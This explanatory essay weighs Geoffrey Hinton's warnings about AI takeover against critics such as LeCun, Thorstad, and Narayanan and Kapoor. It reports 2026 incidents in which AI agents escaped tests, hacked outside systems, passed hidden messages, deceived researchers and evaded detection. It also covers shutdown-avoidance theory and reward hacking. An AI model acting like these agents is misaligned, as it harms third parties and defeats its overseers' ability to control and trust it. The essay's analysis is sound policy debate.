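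The general rule is weaker than it sounds, because ministers give orders to scientists who are cleverer than they are, and shareholders can dismiss a brilliant chief executive. But scientists and executives need salaries and fear prison, and they are only a little more intelligent than the people they answer to. Hinton's example suggests that the less intelligent party needs some special source of power over the other, though it does not prove that people could never have such power over AI.

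Some people expect engineers to build that hold into AI from the start. Hinton replies that nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Engineers write the program that makes it learn, and the network takes its structure from the data, so there is no obvious place to put in kindness. They can influence it much as parents bring up a child, by rewarding good behaviour, punishing bad behaviour and, above all, setting good examples. He complains that developers train chatbots on everything they can find, including the diaries of serial killers.

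The best-known training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped devise. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In Field's account of their Toronto lectures, both Christiano and Hinton regard the method as a temporary fix. A model that deceives the person rating it can get the same score as a model that helped.

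In August 2025 Hinton developed his example of a mother and baby into a proposal that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that a superintelligence would protect people even though it could overpower them. He had come to this view only a few months earlier, according to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He thinks most such AI mothers would choose to keep the instinct, because they would not want people to die. If he is right, a system designed this way would stay safe because of the same tendency to preserve its goals that makes a badly designed system hard to correct.

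Nobody knows how to train a model to care about people or how to tell real care from a good imitation. Even a superintelligence that did care could overrule people, as mothers overrule their babies, usually for the babies' own good. People who could not overrule it in turn would have lost control, as Hinton accepts. "We are not going to be fully in control anymore," he says in GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*.

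By May 2026 Hinton was complaining that hardly anyone was working on AI that cares about people, which he blamed on competition. He said rivalry between bands of chimps had made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and he expected the race to build the smartest AI to produce beings that "aren't nice" to people.

### How Hinton's estimates have changed

Hinton's best-known estimate, a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years, was a quick answer on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. Asked whether he had changed his mind about his earlier estimate of 10%, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%," according to NDTV. Asked whether the odds had gone up, he said "If anything," and explained that people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves. He gave no calculation. His estimates are easy to confuse because they concern different events.

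| Date | Event | Hinton's estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | AI becomes more intelligent than people | 50% within 5 to 20 years | *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* |
| December 2024 | Same | 50% within 4 to 19 years | *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* |
| December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% within 30 years | NDTV |
| June 2025 | AI displaces and wipes out people | 10% to 20% | Rogelberg |
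| May 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% within 30 years | Lichtenberg |
| September 2026 | AI escapes human control | Well above 1% and well below 99% | Wood |

Taken together, the two estimates from December 2024 are less gloomy than the headlines about them. If AI has at least a 50% chance of overtaking people within 30 years, and extinction could happen only if it does, then a 20% chance of extinction implies at least a 60% chance that people would survive being overtaken.

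The September 2026 range is so wide that it excludes only the views of people who are nearly certain either way, whom Hinton had called crazy in 2024. Since he also concedes that experts are guessing, the 10% to 20% is best read as a sign of how worried he is. Critics ask whether such numbers are too uncertain to guide law.

His sense of how much time is left has changed much more. In September 2026 he said that most experts expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, and he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In an interview on 6 October, which the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 covered in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he thought there might be one or two years left to prepare, because models were improving quickly and had begun to help develop their successors.

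In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton acknowledges that some researchers expect AI to overtake people sooner than he does and others later. Field reports that Christiano, speaking in Toronto in November 2026, saw "meaningful risks" of an AI takeover "even in the next six to 12 months".

Hinton said in an interview with PPC Land that he talks about takeover so much because people thought it was science fiction and he wanted to use his reputation to tell them otherwise, not because he thinks it matters more than other threats.

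### What AI agents did during tests in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been assigned to work out how to exploit a software flaw. According to Hinton, they also worked out how to collaborate and then deceived human researchers to hide what they had done. Ma describes hundreds of agents, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research non-profit, told a US Senate subcommittee that there were about a thousand and that they called themselves the "Swarm" (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He also testified that the agents knew the attack went beyond their assigned tasks.

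More incidents came to light over the following weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups found the agents had used at least ten other websites to pass messages. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. Kokotajlo said that several swarms had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own internal systems. METR's evaluators could investigate only one incident and had six days on the premises to do it.

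Anthropic had similar problems. It disclosed in July that its models had accessed three companies' systems during tests. In Toronto, Christiano described another case, from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for it.

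These events support Hinton's argument about subgoals. While working on tasks people had set, the agents adopted aims nobody had given them, such as escaping and avoiding detection. Before 2026 the evidence for this came mostly from thought experiments and small staged tests. The incidents also count against relying on safety tests alone, because the agents in the July attack had apparently received some training in good behaviour and had "reasonable-looking" scores in OpenAI's evaluations, according to Kokotajlo.

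These incidents do not amount to loss of control, because people found out and could still act. There is also no sign that the agents sought power for its own sake. OpenAI's agents had been working on a hacking problem, so their behaviour reveals little about how an agent would handle an ordinary task such as sorting invoices. The agents were also far from superintelligent, and some of what happened was an ordinary computer security failure that a better-built test environment might have prevented.

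Kokotajlo fears that people may not notice in time if something similar happens in a year or two. He points out that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and that they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding what they have done. The fact that people caught these agents is reassuring only if people would also catch more capable ones.

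### Would a machine want to dominate?

The best-known objection to Hinton comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because humans have both. High status in a group helped our ancestors survive and have children, so evolution made us want it. AI did not evolve this way. On this view, it would have an urge to dominate or survive only if its designers gave it one, and they don't have to.

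Hinton can agree about the urge and still worry, because an agent doesn't need an instinct to see that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a blog essay from August 2026, goes further and argues that an engineer might suppress an instinct, but would have to dismantle the system's reasoning itself to remove a conclusion the system had reached by reasoning.

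That goes too far, because what a system concludes also depends on what it values. An agent that valued accepting correction far more than finishing its task could reason perfectly well and still let people switch it off. LeCun is right that nothing about intelligence makes AI seek control. The disagreement is over whether engineers can reliably give AI the right values, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they cannot yet.

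Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him on stage in Toronto in June 2025. Kalvapalle (2025) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* that Frosst accepted that AI safety was important but disputed how large the risks were and what form they would take. They also disagreed about consciousness. Hinton thought language models were quite close to people, while Frosst called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree".

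The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint after Hinton's talk in May 2026. He wrote that researchers were creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, rather than creating beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. But an AI agent can break into a company's computers whether or not it experiences anything, so Hinton could be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness. Frosst's doubt about the size of the risk is harder to answer, because Hinton has no measurement of it.

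### From useful subgoals to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but argues that they would not necessarily pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent that did pursue power might also stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that people who predict a takeover have shown that power is useful, but have only assumed that agents would pursue it to that extreme.

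He examines two ways of filling the gap. The first begins with training that goes wrong because developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to satisfy the stand-in. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another had to open chests with keys and learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand far more about what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everybody tumours for research.

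The second is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a limited number of states, each with a reward. They defined the agent's power in a state *s* as follows.

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the expected value of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it followed the best possible plan, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient agent. The expected value is an average over the different rewards the states might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well in future, whatever turns out to be rewarding.

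Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, moving to a state with more options is at least as likely to be the best choice as moving to one with fewer. Being switched off leaves no options. For example, suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state has a different reward and the rewards are shuffled at random, being switched off is the best choice only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally avoid shutdown, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at the expense of others.

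In reply, Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. Because Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most agents would go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they would not, because an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is just another way of being switched off, then counting options is a poor way to predict what the agent will do. Also, nobody chooses an AI system's values by shuffling them at random. A person could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the road, but the number of possible crimes does not make a decent person more likely to commit one.

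This is a strong argument against treating the theorem as a forecast. The GPT-4o example is much weaker, because it tests how a model answers moral questions. A month after Thorstad's paper came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently knowing this was outside their task. Still, a break-in is far less serious than permanently disempowering humanity, and nobody has shown that agents would do that.

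Thorstad disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Hinton's worry also doesn't depend on a claim that broad, because one sufficiently powerful agent could be enough if nothing else could stop it. Thorstad shows that nobody has proved a takeover likely, but this leaves open how likely it is.

### Would people get several chances to intervene?

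A superintelligence could not harm anyone until people had built it, supplied it with electricity and chips, and given it some way to act in the world. Critics of Hinton's view argue that each of these steps gives people a chance to stop. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) They identify five checkpoints:

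- deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all
- handing over the resources it needs to run
- creating a fully automated economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- switching it off if it becomes dangerous

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful malevolent computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive as long as they make the chips and run the power stations it depends on. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he too was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

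Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into systems. It could also copy itself to other computers or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage.

Much of this follows from their definition, because a system defined as far better than people at persuasion, planning and hacking will beat them at all three. A real system might be brilliant at programming but poor at running a chip factory, and people could then still stop it. The later checkpoints are therefore more useful against such uneven systems, which seem likely to come first. OpenAI's agents, for example, could send messages through a wiki but did not have their own power supply.

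Swoboda and colleagues think it more promising to focus on whether to build superintelligence, but a decision not to build it would work only if all rival developers agreed to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the need for a slower pace, though Kokotajlo told the Senate that the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down.

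Developers would also have to recognise that the next model was the dangerous one, and new abilities often appear without warning. Researchers understand little about how these systems work internally, and an explanation of a model's behaviour can look convincing and still be wrong. People may well have several chances to intervene, but they could miss the most important one without realising it.

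## The case for putting present harms first

Hinton wants governments to deal with present harms and prepare for superintelligence at the same time. Many of his critics would put present harms well ahead, though they disagree about how real the other danger is. Some reject the danger entirely. The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, holds that people decide which tasks AI performs, and that anyone who thinks AI "cares" about anything beyond its instructions has misunderstood the technology. Others accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic but rank it lower because they think it unlikely or too poorly understood. These critics may still support research and inexpensive rules, whereas those who reject the risk have no reason to support any precaution against it.

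The critics' main arguments concern how little anyone knows about superintelligence, who is responsible for what AI does, who gains from frightening talk about it, and how slowly new technology changes society.

### Harm without bad intent

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave black patients lower scores, even though it had no information about race. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

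The hospital software partly supports Hinton's argument that engineers can freeze a model and measure its bias. The researchers could compare thousands of the software's scores with medical records, which nobody could do with doctors' private hunches. They also found that the bias was much smaller when the software predicted illness as well as cost.

However, the result depends on what the engineers choose to measure. The software predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, so a test of its cost predictions would have shown little wrong. Outsiders also need access to the model's scores and to records of what happened to people, which the owners may refuse to give.

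Freezing a model doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old records contained that information, but a doctor who needed a prediction would not have prescribed them yet. This error wasn't bias against a group, but a test for bias could mislead in the same way.

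Hinton is right that bias is easier to measure in software than in people, but a company might not measure or correct its software's bias unless the law requires it. A law aimed at frontier models wouldn't help much here. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, for example by estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old.

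Job losses are harder to find in the figures. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to discuss the evidence that the journalist Derek Thompson had used to judge AI's effect on the American economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

National averages can hide job losses in particular occupations, such as the substantial losses copywriters and translators had already suffered by 2025. A low unemployment rate also doesn't show whether companies have stopped hiring beginners. But mass unemployment caused by AI, the first short-term risk Hinton mentioned, was still a forecast. People who want to base laws on documented harm have a much stronger case on bias than on jobs.

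### Is superintelligence too uncertain to guide law?

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, replied that it shouldn't be. They don't rule out extinction by AI, and they support some research on it. But they argue that the unknowns grow exponentially the further ahead people forecast, so a law against superintelligence would have to deal with a machine and a surrounding automated economy that nobody can yet describe.

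They add that such a law could do damage if the forecast were wrong. Limits on publishing models openly make sense if the aim is to stop an AI that could spread across networks beyond human control. If no such AI is coming, the same limits make it harder for outsiders to examine models and easier for a few companies to become monopolies. Governments can also pass only so many laws a year.

Richards and colleagues compare the argument for giving extinction priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. If extinction is infinitely bad, its expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, so even the smallest chance of it outranks every other problem. They point out that hardly any AI researchers act as though they believed this. If they did, they would want to stop all AI research at once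 and perhaps bomb data centres. Governments don't reason this way about asteroids either. They spend relatively little on deflecting them, even though a large one could wipe out humanity, because an impact is so unlikely.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, takes a more moderate position. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set it out in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how much attention and money superintelligence receives. They are especially critical of *longtermism*, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

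Those who put present harms first accuse longtermists of false precision. People can measure the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but a probability that AI will match people by 2030 comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. Multiplying that probability by trillions of possible future lives produces an enormous number but adds no knowledge. Rights and dignity are hard to include in such a calculation, so they get less weight without anyone having argued that they matter less.

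Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with a short and simple chain of causes. They describe a longer chain in which human rights abuses erode democracy, weakened societies can no longer cooperate, and the world fails to deal with some other existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals, although longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that further research is needed to establish how common this bias is.

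These are good reasons not to put Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate into a formula, but weaker reasons to do nothing. The case for protection against a takeover that would harm people alive today doesn't depend on an infinite loss or concern for future generations. People who expect superintelligence to be distant are also forecasting. Richards and colleagues placed extinction by AI in the distant future, and three years later Hinton thought people might have only a year or two left to prepare. He may well be wrong, but if a government waits until experts agree, it may not have time to pass a law.

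Loi and colleagues argue more convincingly that many executives and researchers discuss when superintelligence will arrive as if nobody could prevent it, and then ask only how to make it safe. AlgorithmWatch wants governments and citizens to decide which systems they want at all. But people who would ban superintelligence can use the same argument, since governments can refuse to allow something that isn't inevitable.

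### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does?

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender were among the researchers who objected to the 2023 letter calling for a pause. With two colleagues, they replied that the harms of AI follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of thinking machines as hype that serves the companies selling them. On this view, talk of machines with their own aims hides the choices people make. If a hiring program is biased, the decisions belong to the company that chose how to build it and the company that chose to use it on applicants, and a court can hold both to account.

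In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test and attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reconstruct 64 days of events, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that the incident was a series of ordinary management failures. If they are right, it is not a counterexample to the case for putting present harms first.

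| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting on to the internet against the rules | Did not shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network, which researchers traced to agents using an internal tool as a message board | Staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
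| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that someone had taken administrator-level control of the same tool | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face | Left the research models running |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible | Shut down the research models on 23 July but found a last copy running on 29 July |

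About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, including passwords and ways of breaking into systems. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They warn that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may inadvertently help the company defend itself, because the incident will then look like a new and unforeseeable problem.

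Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a similar point when he told NPR that describing the agent as acting on its own deflects some criticism from OpenAI (covered in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that the phrase "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

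The table makes it hard to disagree about responsibility, but a company can be fully responsible for an accident that its engineers don't understand. When a chemical plant explodes, its owner is liable, and investigators still need to find out why the reaction went out of control. Nguyen and colleagues go beyond responsibility when they describe a model's outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions. Nobody at OpenAI decided to have the agents attack Hugging Face. To prevent another attack, engineers must be able to predict what agents will do when the instructions leave them a choice.

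Singh and Samir Passi use the term *delegated discretion* for the freedom a company gives an agent to choose how to carry out a task. In their account, the company is responsible for granting that freedom, but the agent may still use it in unexpected ways. Hinton is concerned about this unexpected behavior, and he can accept everything Nguyen and colleagues conclude about blame.

### The argument from human frailty

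Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more general version of the responsibility argument from what critics have said in the press. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human weaknesses, such as designers failing to foresee a problem, users trusting a system too much, regulators looking after their own interests, and some people being malicious. Reducing these weaknesses would therefore reduce the existential risk, and there are plenty of other reasons to do so. So governments have little need to spend heavily on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

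Swoboda and colleagues think the last step of this argument fails. A government can work on human weaknesses and also study takeovers, unless someone shows that it lacks the resources for both. It may even need to study takeovers to find out which weaknesses matter most.

They also question whether human weakness is always necessary. Several research teams might each behave sensibly and publish results that become dangerous only when someone combines them. A defender of the argument can reply that combining them without enough care is a weakness too. But if every accident with technology counts as human weakness, the advice to reduce human weakness is empty.

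People may also be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough to keep AI safe. Swoboda and colleagues observe that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree sharply about the risk, so at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This is worrying if safety depends on human judgement.

The events at OpenAI suggest that the argument is right about causes but too optimistic about remedies. Staff could have prevented the break-in by taking the May and June warnings seriously, which required no theory of superintelligence. But takeover scenarios are largely about AI systems cooperating against the people in charge, and having thought about that makes it easier to see why a message board full of agents was alarming.

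### Do companies gain by sounding dangerous?

Many of the people who warn that AI could end humanity also sell AI. In a 2023 article in Undark, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork." He thought most people who had signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI were sincere, but that the statement helped the industry in two ways.

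One reason for companies to emphasize extinction is that a hypothetical danger costs them less than a present one. To deal with bias, surveillance or lost jobs, a company has to pay staff and perhaps give up sales. Calo expected that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. The other reason is publicity, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Businesses therefore fear being left behind without it, and politicians fear that China will get ahead.

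Loi and colleagues add that companies have little to lose financially from a focus on superintelligence. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it causes human extinction. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential threat as though they were only watching it, and leave someone else to prevent it.

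The companies' lobbying gives some support to the argument that they find it useful to talk about extinction but don't want to obey laws meant to prevent it. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but he also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if European rules became too burdensome. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and the governor vetoed it.

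More recent behaviour fits Calo's prediction less well. According to Singh, by September 2026 OpenAI was backing a provision of the proposed FRONTIER Act that would make independent verification mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised outside evaluators about as much access as their own employees have. OpenAI may hope to avoid stricter rules by supporting this one, or expect it to burden smaller rivals more. Either way, mandatory checks would demand more of it than the workshops Calo predicted.

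The claim that alarm brings in money is harder to support. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and frightened people. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be hard to explain if the company wanted the public to be frightened.

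Some of the people giving warnings also have nothing to gain from making AI sound powerful. Hinton left Google before he gave his warning. Gary Marcus is an even stronger example, because he has argued for years that neural networks do not understand the world and that human-level AI is further away than Hinton thinks. Yet in 2023, in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus agreed with every worry Hinton had just expressed, from fake images to machines that people could not control. He had endorsed the call for a pause, and he wanted an international agency for AI.

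Executives can also have a commercial interest in reassuring people about AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he urged people to concentrate on current problems, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, dismissed Hinton's figure. It is sensible to discount what executives say about their own products, whether they call them safe or terrifying, but their motives don't make them wrong or indicate how dangerous superintelligence would be.

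### AI as "normal technology"

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most complete alternative to Hinton's view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world and stayed under human control.

Their reasoning starts with the steps between a discovery and its effects, any of which can be slow. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two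 decades to develop because they could not safely learn from millions of failures, as a chess program can in a few hours of practice games.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea that greater intelligence must bring control. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims, or *alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting its power. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs for a task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading in a stock-market crash.

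They expect businesses to do much of this out of self-interest. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it depends largely on events that have not happened yet, so more measurement would not remove the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research into the risk from misaligned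 AI before imposing drastic restrictions.

Unlike astronomers, who could watch YR4 without bringing it any closer, researchers will get some of the most useful evidence about very capable AI only by building and testing it.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to centre on *resilience*, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents whatever their cause. In the case of phishing, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Email filters and safer browsers work against phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. For engineered viruses, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen attempts to obtain the materials.

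They admit that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Wide access to powerful AI helps defenders and prevents a few companies or governments from gaining too much control. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hinton fears, wide access also makes it more likely that somebody will build it or release it. Restricting access has the opposite effects. They don't expect a compromise to work, though some measures, such as making companies more transparent, help in either case.

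Thompson accepts their account of slow economic change but not their view of safety. He points out that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI develops dangerous abilities its makers did not expect, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, so they rely instead on strengthening defences. They also doubt that restrictions would last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet controlling it has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and rivals can catch up with the leading models within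 months.

### What changed after the 2026 breakouts

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected tests to weed out badly behaved systems before they could do harm, but OpenAI's agents did harm during a test. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before most people can use them. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking while remaining weak in others.

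These are substantial concessions, because in their 2025 essay Kapoor and Narayanan treated risk as arising mainly from how people use AI, and expected market forces to do most to control it. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for investment in better methods of control and for standards on how AI companies run themselves. And they think the evidence that agents could soon make cyberattacks widespread is strong enough to justify urgent action.

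They do not share Hinton's view of the danger. They see the breakouts mainly as security failures that known control methods would have prevented, and they would put additional money into control before alignment. They reject the assumption that an agent outside human control is bound to cause a catastrophe. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

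Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for society to notice and respond. The agents were bad at covering their tracks and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, agrees that the immediate damage was limited, but notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The hypothesis depends on people continuing to catch such agents, and Kokotajlo doubts that they will.

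By November the two were taking rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and wrote that they expected AI to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster. They have run first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced, and intend to repeat the tests as models improve. They still hold that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

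## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Many people who put present harms first also think that warnings like Hinton's take attention and resources away from those harms. Whether this distraction argument is right depends on how readers, voters, funders and legislators react to such warnings, not on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Researchers have some evidence about those reactions.

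### The argument and who makes it

Almost as soon as Hinton left Google, critics argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to him by warning against science fiction "dressed up as science" and asking people to concentrate on today's problems. The next month an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that such critics want to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

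Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial's complaint that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The editorial also complained that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Academic ethicists say much the same in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, and they partly blame the reporters who invite these executives and technologists to speak.

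In April 2024, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called Hinton's claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said that focusing on it distracted from more important things. Richards and colleagues worried more broadly that talk of extinction by AI would draw attention away from problems such as climate change and nuclear war.

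Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaints about AI policy into premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI
   - increases hype and investment
   - lets executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation
   - helps AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks
   - leads politicians to concentrate legislation on AI that does not exist yet.
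2. Talk that has these effects distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so their reasoning is worth checking.

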